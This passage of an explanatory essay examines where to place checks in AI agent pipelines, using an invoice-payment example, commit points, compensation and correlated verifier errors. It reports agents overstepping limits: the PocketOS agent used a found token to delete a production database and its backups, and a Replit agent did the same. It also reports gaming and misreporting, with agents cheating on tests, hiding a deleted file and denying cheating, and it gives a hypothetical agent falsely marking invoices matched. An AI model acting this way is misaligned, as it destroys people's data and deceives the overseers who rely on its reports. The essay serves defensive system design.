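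Suppose that 95 of every 100 invoices are clear and the pipeline always gets them right, while five are poor scans that it always gets wrong. A perfect end check would reject those five every time. But if the check is a language model whose verdict varies, and it misses 1% of wrong results on each attempt, retrying increases the number of wrong payments. After one attempt per invoice, the company has paid 0.05 wrong invoices on average. After up to 100 attempts, it has paid about three. With unlimited retries, it eventually pays all five.

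Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in one standard collection, accepted those that passed the collection's tests, and then checked the accepted solutions with much more thorough tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a solution that passed the first tests was more likely to be wrong. The share of wrong solutions among the accepted ones therefore rose with the number of attempts.

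Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed. Even with unlimited retries, some of them could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts to allow if a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a right one does good. For all four models compared, the best limit was five or fewer, even if attempts cost nothing. The models are from 2024, but any check that sometimes accepts wrong work similarly limits how much retrying can help.

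In practice, repeated attempts are far from independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) looks at a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three, but it solved only 81.2%. The agent made those attempts in the same context (the text the model works from), so earlier failures could affect later ones. Another agent started fresh each time, but its attempts weren't independent either, because some tasks were harder than others. It solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent.

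*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models, including larger ones, make more mistakes when their context already contains their own mistakes. An early check that removes a mistake may therefore prevent later ones, an effect the formula pⁿ leaves out.

After a second or third rejection, changing something makes more sense than trying again. The company could ask the supplier for a clearer scan, use a different model, or give the invoice to a person. Some actions, such as sending the money, may not allow a second attempt.

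### A million steps without an error

The largest demonstration of checking at every stage is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers allowed no mistakes.

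A separate agent made each move. Each agent received a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of all the disks, and returned one move and the resulting position. The next agent started from that position. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model.

The check at each step was a vote. The system asked for at least three answers and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these had turned out to be signs of confusion. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, an answer that must lead by k votes is right with probability

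pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers, the chance of a perfect run without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task twice as long costs only a little more than twice as much.

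In the experiment, the system made every move correctly. A short program could have checked the result at the end by replaying the moves and testing whether they obeyed the rules. But at one error in 1,000 steps, restarting after each failure would have taken a 456-digit number of attempts. Claim (b) would classify the votes as a saving in cost, but a saving this large makes an otherwise impractical task possible.

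The task suited the method. The agents already had the strategy and only had to carry it out. Every step had one right answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. The position of 20 disks is short enough to pass on in full. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle too, but they chose it to study how reliably models can carry out long tasks.

Voting also needs no reference, because it compares the answers only with each other. It works when the right answer is the most likely one and the errors are mostly independent. Even in this puzzle, the errors weren't entirely independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. When the researchers kept long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance.

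The company could use a vote for agent 3's currency conversion, although a few lines of code would be cheaper. Voting is riskier for agent 1, because three copies of one model may all misread a smudged €4,800 as €4,300 and unanimously approve the wrong amount.

### When a check repays its budget

The formula n/P assumes that the company can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Suppose its budget covers only 1,000 stage runs for the 100-stage pipeline. If the only check is a perfect one at the end, the company gets ten attempts and has about a 6% chance that any of them succeeds, whereas perfect stage checks make success almost certain. Under a fixed budget, reducing wasted work also makes a correct result more likely.

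Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, build a model around such a budget. Language models often become less accurate as their context grows, which favours dividing a long task among several agents with fresh contexts. But information can get lost when one agent writes a summary for the next. Anchan and Sen use their model to weigh these two losses against each other, and also to consider a verifier at each handoff.

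The verifier and any retry have to share the budget with the agent whose work they check, so the agent has less to spend on getting it right the first time. Let e be the agent's failure rate on this smaller budget, q the share of failures that the verifier catches, and r the chance that the single retry also fails. The failure rate after checking is

e(1 − q) + eqr

The check is worthwhile if the failure rate with it is no higher than that of an unchecked agent that can use the verifier's and the retry's share of the budget for its own work. Anchan and Sen reduce q, the share of failures the verifier catches, when the agent and the verifier can fail for the same reason. If a verifier would otherwise catch 80% of failures but shares the cause of a quarter of them, q is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

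In an invented example, an agent fails 5% of the time when it has the whole budget and 8% of the time when it shares the budget with a verifier that would catch 80% of independent failures.

| Failures with a shared cause | Retries that fail | Failure rate after checking | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 3.6% | Yes |
| 50% | 8% | 5.1% | No |
| 25% | 50% | 5.6% | No |

The verifier is equally capable in all three rows. The check's value depends on whether the verifier fails when the agent does and whether a retry repeats the mistake. These two kinds of dependence, which the simple arithmetic left out, can turn a useful check into a waste of money.

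The model also explains why Meyerson and colleagues had each agent pass the full position of the disks to the next. If each handoff has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing something that matters, a chain of a million handoffs succeeds only about once in 22,000 runs, however good the votes are, because checking an agent's work doesn't restore information that never reached the agent.

Anchan and Sen tested part of their model on 100 accounts each of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. Either one agent processed the whole account, or a chain of agents each handled five transactions and passed a short note to the next. With 50 transactions, the single agent got the final balance right 4% of the time and the chain 18%. With 100, the single agent was right 0% of the time and the chain 10%. The model's predictions for error-free work were within 9 percentage points of the results. But the experiment had no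 verifiers, so it did not test the condition for when a check is worth the budget it uses.

The experiment also shows why a stage check needs to account for the input a step received. Some transactions were fees calculated as a percentage of the balance. Late in the accounts, the chain of agents got only 3 of 55 fees wrong when the balance before them was right, but 283 of 340 when it was already wrong. Often the agent had calculated the fee correctly from a wrong balance. Comparing each fee with the correct one would have attributed these errors to the wrong agent, so Anchan and Sen left fees out when they measured how often a step failed.

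The company could test the condition on 500 invoices it has already paid correctly. It would run them twice with the same budget each time, once with a verifier after agent 1 and once with a better model for agent 1 instead. Comparing the readings with the actual payments would show which arrangement leaves fewer errors for the end check to find.

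## Actions that cannot be undone

The calculations about restarts depend on the recovery premise, which is that a rejected attempt wastes only the work that went into it. This premise holds for a file, which the program can send again, but not for a payment, a sent email or a deleted database.

Suppose agent 5 pays every invoice as soon as it receives the draft, and the company runs a flawless check the next morning. If each of the five stages is right 95% of the time, 226 of every 1,000 payments are wrong. The check finds all 226, but only after the money has gone. A check before payment that missed 1% of wrong drafts would have let about two through.

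Claim (b), that earlier checks affect only cost, is false for a company that checks its payments the morning after they go out. If each stage repeats its work until it passes a check that misses one error in ten, wrong payments fall from 226 to 26 per 1,000. Improving the morning check could not reduce the number of wrong payments, because they have already been made.

A commit point is the moment after which nobody can undo an action or recall a result. A check can prevent harm only if it comes before that moment. In the file transfer, the finished copy can stay on the disk unused until the checksums agree. A completed payment can't be held for a check in this way, because the money has already moved.

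### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was working in a test environment with Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Gizmochina, the agent ran into a mismatch in account credentials and tried to fix it without asking Crane. It searched the code, found an access token in a separate file, and used it to send a command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The command deleted the storage volume behind the production database, which customers depended on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the same command also deleted the backups, and that the deletion took nine seconds.

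The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped to restore data within an hour of getting involved, but still projects that a full reconstruction would take weeks. The deletion may therefore have been less final than it first looked, but restoring the data could not undo the 30-hour outage for the rental businesses.

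Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. But an instruction isn't a check if only the agent it is supposed to restrain applies it. Checking the agent's finished work wouldn't have helped either, because a test of whether the credentials now matched would not have covered the production database, and a test of the database would have detected the deletion too late to prevent it.

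The check that would have stopped the deletion belonged at Railway, after the command arrived and before it ran. Railway's software couldn't determine whether Crane wanted to delete a production volume, but Railway could have asked him or waited a day before erasing anything. A token that worked only in the test environment would also have blocked the command.

In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a production database and told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases. Backups are a poor safeguard if the agent can delete them too. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a server migration in which Anthropic's Claude Code deleted both a site's infrastructure and its backups.

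### Is every commit point an end?

A defender of the end-to-end argument can reply that the deletion was a separate effect, whose end was the point where Railway carried it out. If every commit point is an end for the effect it releases, the argument also covers irreversible actions.

*Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that fits this view. A step that nobody can undo, such as dispensing money from a cash drawer, must come last in its workflow. Designers must therefore split a task with several such steps into several workflows, each ending with one of them.

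Suppose agent 2 emails the German supplier to say that the company has approved the invoice and will pay on Friday. Under this rule, the invoice pipeline becomes two workflows, one ending with the email and the other with the payment. Much of the original argument then applies to each. A check just before the email can catch a mistake by agent 1 or agent 2, and if it rejects the email, they only have to repeat their work. If that check is good enough, earlier checks in the same workflow only save effort.

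But nobody can judge the final result when the email goes out, because it doesn't exist yet. The company can confirm that the chairs arrived and that it hasn't paid for them, but it can't confirm that agent 4 will use the right bank account. Even just before the payment, the company can check only the instruction, which the bank may still refuse. The company therefore also needs to check afterwards what happened, although by then it is too late to prevent a mistake.

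A task can fail even if each step looks correct on its own. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The hotel booking can be correct in every detail and still be useless because the flight booking failed. Someone has to judge the whole trip before the agent makes the first booking that can't be cancelled.

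The reply therefore keeps the end-to-end argument's reasoning but changes where the decisive check belongs. It should come at the last point where a rejection only means having to try again. That point may be in the middle of the pipeline, where the check has to rely partly on a forecast.

### Holding the payment back

The simplest remedy is to delay the irreversible step. Course notes from Temple University distinguish changes to stored data, which a program can undo, from "real" operations such as dispensing cash. The program postpones real operations until it has decided to commit.

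In the invoice pipeline, this staged release could work as follows:

1. Agent 5 writes the payment instruction to an outbox and receives a reply that the payment is queued.
2. The verifier compares that exact instruction with the order, the delivery record and earlier payments.
3. A separate program, the only one with access to the bank account, sends the instruction if the verifier accepts it and discards it otherwise.

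*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which keeps an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and makes reversible changes in a shadow copy so it can validate both before they take effect.

The restriction in step 3 is essential. The PocketOS agent found a token it wasn't supposed to use, and an agent that finds the bank password can bypass the outbox in the same way.

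An approval can also go out of date while a payment waits. If the verifier approves the draft at 11 and someone pays the supplier by hand at noon, releasing the draft at 1 pays the supplier twice. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a similar problem by having four agents work on the same retail order at once, some trying to cancel it and others to change its delivery address. Locking the order only during each separate call left 4.9 conflicts per run, hardly better than the 5.0 with no protection. Their system, Atomix, restarts the work if anything it read has changed before the commit, and it had no conflicts in 100 runs.

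### Two-phase commit

Sometimes several systems must all act or all refrain. The company's ledger should show the chairs as paid if and only if the bank has paid. Two-phase commit is the standard protocol for this:

1. A coordinating program asks the bank and the ledger to prepare the £4,080 payment.
2. Each does everything short of the final step. The bank sets the money aside, and the ledger stores a provisional entry. Each saves enough information to finish or cancel even after a crash, and then votes yes or no.
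3. If both vote yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells them to finish. If either votes no or fails to answer, it tells them to cancel.

Saltzer and colleagues count this protocol as "a sophisticated end-to-end acknowledgement". Here, only the bank's own application can promise to pay.

A yes vote guarantees that a system can carry out an action, but not that the action is right. When a second invoice arrives for the same chairs, the bank has the money and the ledger can accept another entry, so both vote yes. The company could prevent the duplicate payment by giving its verifier a vote as well.

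A bigger obstacle is that most outside services offer no prepare step. A bank that has voted yes must keep the money locked until it receives the decision, and Stonebraker and colleagues don't expect outside services to accept such locks soon because they hurt performance. Without a prepare step, software can only release irreversible actions one after another, and the second may fail after the first has succeeded. The company should therefore pay the supplier before sending the email that announces the payment, because a payment without an email is better for the supplier than an email about a payment that never arrived.

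### Retrying without paying twice

Agent 5 sends the payment instruction, and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may have paid, or it may never have received the instruction. Stonebraker and colleagues say the sender has little choice but to submit the request again. The service must then guarantee idempotency, meaning that receiving a request twice has the same effect as receiving it once.

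Services usually do this with an idempotency key. The company's software gives the payment a unique label, such as PAY-7731, and stores it before the first attempt. The bank records the label together with the outcome. If the label arrives again, the bank returns the recorded outcome and moves no more money.

This protects the company only if the retry carries the same key. An agent that restarts and writes the request again may make up a new one. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2026) proposes deriving the key from a task identifier that stays the same across every call. The choice of identifier also matters, because a key based on the invoice number would let the duplicate invoice through, while one based on the order and delivery would stop it.

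Stonebraker and colleagues describe a fallback for when the bank doesn't support keys, which is to compare balances. Suppose the account held £50,000 before the attempt. If it holds £45,920 afterward, the payment went through. If it still holds £50,000, the company can try again, although the first payment may just be slow. If it holds £47,300, someone else has used the account, and the company can't tell from the balance whether the payment went through.

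### What compensation leaves behind

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses database transactions that run so long that they hold up others. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes. If a later one fails, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for those that have already taken effect.

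A saga for the chairs might look like this, with the compensating actions running from the bottom up:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 reserves £4,080 of the furniture budget | Add £4,080 back to the budget | Another department has cancelled a purchase because the budget looked spent |
| Agent 2 emails the supplier that payment is coming | Send a correction | The supplier has shipped more goods on credit |
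| Agent 5 pays | Ask for a refund | Bank fees and weeks without the money, or the loss of the whole sum if the supplier is bankrupt |

Compensation can't simply restore the old values. If the budget was £10,000 and another invoice took £2,000 after the £4,080 reservation, setting it back to £10,000 would erase the second deduction. The compensating action has to add £4,080 to the remaining £3,920, which gives the correct £8,000.

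Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain why even correct compensation can fail to restore the state that would have existed without the original transaction, because other transactions may already have acted on its result. Compensation guarantees only a consistent state. When a customer returns goods, for example, the shop may already have ordered replacements and added the customer to a mailing list. The refund reverses neither, so the shop needs a policy for both.

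Compensation can also go wrong. arc42's *Saga Pattern* warns that a charge that seemed to have timed out may go through after its refund. In the invoice pipeline, agent 5 might give up on a slow payment and release the budget, and the bank might then pay an hour later.

Still, acting at once and compensating later is sometimes better than waiting. A hotel room may sell out while an agent waits to confirm the flight, so booking the room immediately is worth the risk of a small cancellation fee. Acting early is much harder to justify when a refund depends on a stranger's goodwill.

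### When an agent wrote the transaction

One of Zhang's design principles in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* is "Speculate freely; certify at commit points." Agents explore by making many attempts and discarding most, so Zhang wants exploration to use few resources and be isolated from the outside world. His commit points include irreversible effects, the release of claims, and any moment when the system saves something for later use. An agent that saves a supplier's bank details in shared memory has reached a commit point even though no money has moved, because later payments will rely on those details.

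This makes the checks before a commit point more important. Zhang gives four reasons why recovery afterwards is weaker for agents than for ordinary database programs, one of which is that nobody can reliably replay what an agent did. A database can recover from a crash by repeating logged operations, but a language model may produce different output the second time. Mraz and colleagues suggest logging every model output and tool response so that a restarted task can reuse them up to the failure. The agent may still act differently after that point.

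Information also leaks through an agent's context. Locking a database record doesn't stop an agent from using a number it has already read from that record. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point. That helps only if someone knows which agents read the number and what they did with it.

A third reason is that the system can hold back irreversible effects only if someone has correctly classified the tools that cause them. The fourth is that undo often fails because the system can't identify which state to restore. Zhang cites *EvoUndo* (2026), which studied agents that modify the software they run on. In 600 tasks, the system failed to undo 197 changes that had worked, and repeated attempts at ordinary repair fixed none of these failures. Feedback about the actual state fixed 38 of 48 failures in one group, while a richer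 language for describing recovery steps fixed 142 of 143 in another. These figures only partly support Zhang, since the larger group seems to have needed better ways to express an undo.

Undoing an action may also require information that the action destroys. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides every tool into three parts. The first saves what a reversal would need, the second acts, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies its structure and contents. Payments and external emails cannot be reversed, so the system blocks them until all agents earlier in the order have committed.

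The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and even fewer offered a way to undo effects in the outside world.

### Messages that should not have gone out

Mohammadi and colleagues compared several of these mechanisms on messages that nobody could recall once sent. They made a workflow fail for one of five reasons, such as a timeout, a tool failure or a veto before the commit, and counted how often its message went out anyway. They tested each mechanism on 500 such cases.

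| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly classified | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message held until commit | 0 |

In a matching test, every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix did not score zero by blocking everything. Compensation did badly because it can't unsend a message, and replaying sometimes sent the message again. Two other methods that held messages back also scored zero, but each needed more code for every tool.

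Checkpoint replay did about as well as Atomix in a separate test of recovery from faults. In simulated customer service tasks for a retailer, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay finished 16. None of the other methods finished more than two. Restoring an earlier state is a good way to recover when the outside world can be restored too.

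The 300 messages sent after a wrong classification show how much depends on labeling the tools correctly. If the company labels its bank transfer as reversible, the payment will go out before the verifier checks it. Even with correct labels, Atomix only provides a place for a check just before the commit. The company has to supply a check that can distinguish the second invoice from the first.

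## When the end cannot be trusted to check

A check made just before a payment leaves is only as good as whoever carries it out. This was not a concern in the 1984 file transfer example. Saltzer and colleagues say that the network may fail, but as Clark and Blumenthal point out, they also assume, without saying so, that the computers at the ends are reliable and that the two ends trust each other.

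Suppose instead that computer B deliberately alters the file after receiving it. When the program asks for a checksum, B can send the one for the correct version. The checksums match, but the user has a bad copy. A longer checksum wouldn't help, because B isn't computing it from the altered file on its disk. Clark and Blumenthal conclude that every careful procedure has to rely on some components the user simply trusts.

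They also distinguish trust from reliability. A component can work perfectly and still serve someone whose interests differ from those of the person depending on it. For AI checkers, a further difficulty is that the checker may be honest and capable but make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. The trust premise therefore contains three requirements:

- *Competence*: the checker can tell a right result from a wrong one.
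- *Independence*: it does not fail on the same cases as the producer, the agent whose work it checks.
- *Interest*: whoever controls the check wants an honest answer.

### Trust-to-trust

Clark and Blumenthal propose replacing the end-to-end argument with a "trust-to-trust argument", in which a function needs the help of the application at a point "where it can be trusted to do its job". The application's principals decide which points those are.

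On this view, a user can delegate a function and still follow the end-to-end argument. Clark and Blumenthal treat each user and the services that user has chosen to trust as one end. The sender of an email and her outgoing mail server form one end, and the recipient and his server form the other. Web publishers similarly hand their pages to content delivery networks, companies that keep copies on many servers and send them to readers. The Web's standards include no way to confirm that a reader got the right page, but publishers rely on these companies anyway because a careless one would lose its customers.

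A service belongs inside the circle of trust only if the user could have chosen another. The email users in Africa who numbered their messages had no alternative to their provider's failing server, so the provider had little reason to improve it. They trusted one another's numbering instead. Two parties who distrust each other may both choose to rely on a third, as a shopper and an online shop rely on a credit card company.

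The obvious objection is that this version permits any placement. The 1984 argument at least moved functions out of the network and towards the application. If a function may go wherever someone trusts it to work, then the M.I.T. programmers who relied on packet checksums were following the rule. Clark and Blumenthal concede that once an application includes servers of its own, the original argument allows "diametrically opposed" interpretations. They also suggest, by analogy with the original, that two ends should solve what they can before involving a third party, but add that the analogy "may be nonsense".

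The trust-to-trust argument survives this objection because it requires a point that will in fact do the job, not just one that people believe will do it. The faulty gateway at M.I.T. was not such a point, whatever the programmers believed. The argument also excludes services that a user never chose. But it provides no way to tell whether trust is justified before something goes wrong. That requires evidence about the particular checker, and some of this evidence exists for AI models.

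### Competence on the producer's own errors

Suppose the company tests its verifier by changing the amounts on 100 old invoices at random, and the verifier detects 95 of the changes. That 5% miss rate may be too low to use in the earlier formula for the share of accepted results that are wrong, because agent 1's mistakes aren't random. Agent 1 may read a smudged 8 as a 3, and the verifier may do the same.

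*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the miss rate as a property of each error. A checker can be very good at catching random errors and still accept most of the errors its producer tends to make. Measuring the relevant miss rate requires testing the checker on the producer's own errors.

Extra checks can't remove errors of this kind. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of ordinary errors, but one in five of agent 1's errors is of a type the verifier always misses. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%. Adding a second, similar check lowers the rate to 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%, compared with about 8% if the two checks were independent. A third lowers it only to 20.1%. However many similar checks the company adds, the rate never falls below 20%.

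Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at checking one's own work on it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge, and then judge whether answers were correct. They measured how much a judge helped by taking the share of accepted answers that were right and subtracting the share of all answers that were right. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of those a judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

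The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged answers from a different family (a group of related models, such as Llama 3). Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This may partly be because some models already check their work while solving. One family showed signs of doing so in 96% of its answers, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

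### Checkers that make the same mistakes

If a verifier accepts exactly the errors that its producer makes, it catches nothing, however accurate it is on average. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for cases in between. Suppose two models judge the same false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as they coincide more often. The share of false claims that both accept is

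p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will be accepted by both. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the first model makes every error that the second one does.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families, which judged the same claims in five collections. They read each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and with probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With probes, both models in a pair accepted about 9% of the false claims on average. Comparing their verdicts exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors, because the other model shared the rest.

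Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one kind of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the first term of the formula depends only on the models' error rates, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the company would learn far more by testing particular pairs than by checking whether the models come from different families.

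Lu and colleagues found that judges from another family help most, which seems to conflict with this result, but they had one model judge what another had produced. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge claims that somebody else had written. A model reviewing its own answer is likely to find its own reasoning convincing. Using a judge from another family avoids that problem, but it doesn't remove misconceptions that most models share.

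Such misconceptions are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even across providers. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one, so the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider.

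Adding more checkers runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

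k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so a panel may do better on clearer questions, though these don't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often failed to pick it out.

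Measuring models two at a time can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed the same 17, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems may have mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

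A second model can still help. In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text that a model had written. One review by the original model in a fresh session plus one by a top model from another company found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may be due to that model's skill as well as its difference from the original. Because the errors were planted, the result is weak evidence about mistakes that a model makes by itself. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work, which shows that a second model needs to be competent as well as different.

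Asking models about opposite claims can reveal some shared errors, even without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model, for example, whether one number is less than another and whether it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The test misses errors when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the collection.

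Two models that both read a smudged €4,800 as €4,300 would pass such a test, since each would consistently put the total below €4,500. The purchase order for 40 chairs at €120 each would expose the mistake, because the smudge isn't on the order. Using a different model may not make a checker independent if it reads the same bad scan, but a separate source of information can, even if the checker runs on the same model as the producer.

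### Agents that report their own success

An agent that checks its own work is the least independent kind of checker, and its report may be all that anyone reads. If the agent misjudges its result, the report will contain the same mistake, and a reader who has only the report can't notice it.

An agent can also report a false success by cheating, which means passing the test of success without achieving the task's purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did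 not report this.

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so the rates don't carry over directly to paying invoices. The size of the range still matters, because a company that accepts its agents' reports without checking them might run a small risk with one model and a very large one with another, and it couldn't tell which from the reports alone.

Asking an agent directly is not much better. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, published in July 2026, five leading models all took prohibited shortcuts in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The models acknowledged doing wrong less than half the time when testers asked them afterwards whether they had cheated.

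The AI Security Institute found the cheating by having a separate model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. It tested this monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. A checker needs this kind of competence test, with cases that come from real agents at work. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some instances.

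Suppose agent 2 has instructions to leave no invoice unmatched by the end of the day. It can't match 12 of the day's 200 invoices, so it marks them as matched anyway. Its report of "200 of 200 matched" agrees with the log, because agent 2 also wrote the log. The company can use such reports to decide where to look, but it should count an invoice as matched only when the purchase order and the delivery record agree with it, and as paid only when the bank statement shows the payment.

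### Functions that protect others from the end

Some functions exist to limit what whoever controls an endpoint can do to other people, and that person may not want the check to work. In the cases so far, the person wanted an accurate check and only had trouble getting one.

Congestion control is Moors's main example. Congestion occurs when computers send more data than a network can carry. On the Internet, TCP deals with it mostly from the sender's computer, by treating missing packets as a sign of congestion and sending more slowly. A sender that didn't slow down would get its data through faster and leave less capacity for those that did. Moors considers it naive to expect commercial users to slow down for the sake of others. He argues that the network is responsible for keeping its users from interfering with one another, and that it has no reason to trust them to cooperate.

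Senders are also poorly informed about congestion. They can only infer it from lost packets, and on a wireless link noise may cause those losses instead. Each sender has to work out the state of the network separately, whereas a buildup of traffic is directly visible inside the network. Still, most Internet traffic already depended on senders to control congestion when Moors wrote in 2002. Their cooperation probably lasted, despite their interests, because few people ever alter the networking software on their computers.

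Moors concludes that endpoints are not well suited to controlling congestion. But a sender is the end only for its own data. Sharing the network fairly serves all the users together, and the network's operator can act for them. Moors decides where a function belongs by considering who is responsible for it and how far that party can trust others to perform it. By this test, congestion control belongs with the operator.

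Network-wide encryption is a similar case. Saltzer and colleagues allow it as an exception, to stop users and programs from leaking secrets. The encryption can be crude, with every computer using the same key as long as someone changes it often, because its only aim is to keep outsiders from reading what leaves the system.

Encryption by the network and encryption by the applications can't replace each other. If the network uses one key per computer, its encryption doesn't show a recipient which user wrote a message, so the applications still need their own. Encryption by the applications can't stop a program designed to leak data, because that program could send its messages unencrypted. Since the applications can't prevent such leaks however much work they do, the network's encryption is more than a performance enhancement here. Claim (b), that intermediate checks affect only performance,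 therefore doesn't apply to functions that restrict what the ends can do.

The paying company also has a divided interest, because it will look hard for overpayments but has less reason to look for underpayments. The supplier has the opposite incentive. If agent 1 misreads €4,800 as €4,300, the supplier will probably complain about the missing €500 within weeks. A verifier that compares the company's payments with the supplier's monthly statement would benefit from both parties' incentives to check.

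### Limits that an agent cannot enforce on itself

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents. They ask where a company should enforce limits on the data an agent may send and the services it may contact. Many existing systems put these limits in the agent's instructions or training and rely on the agent to obey them.

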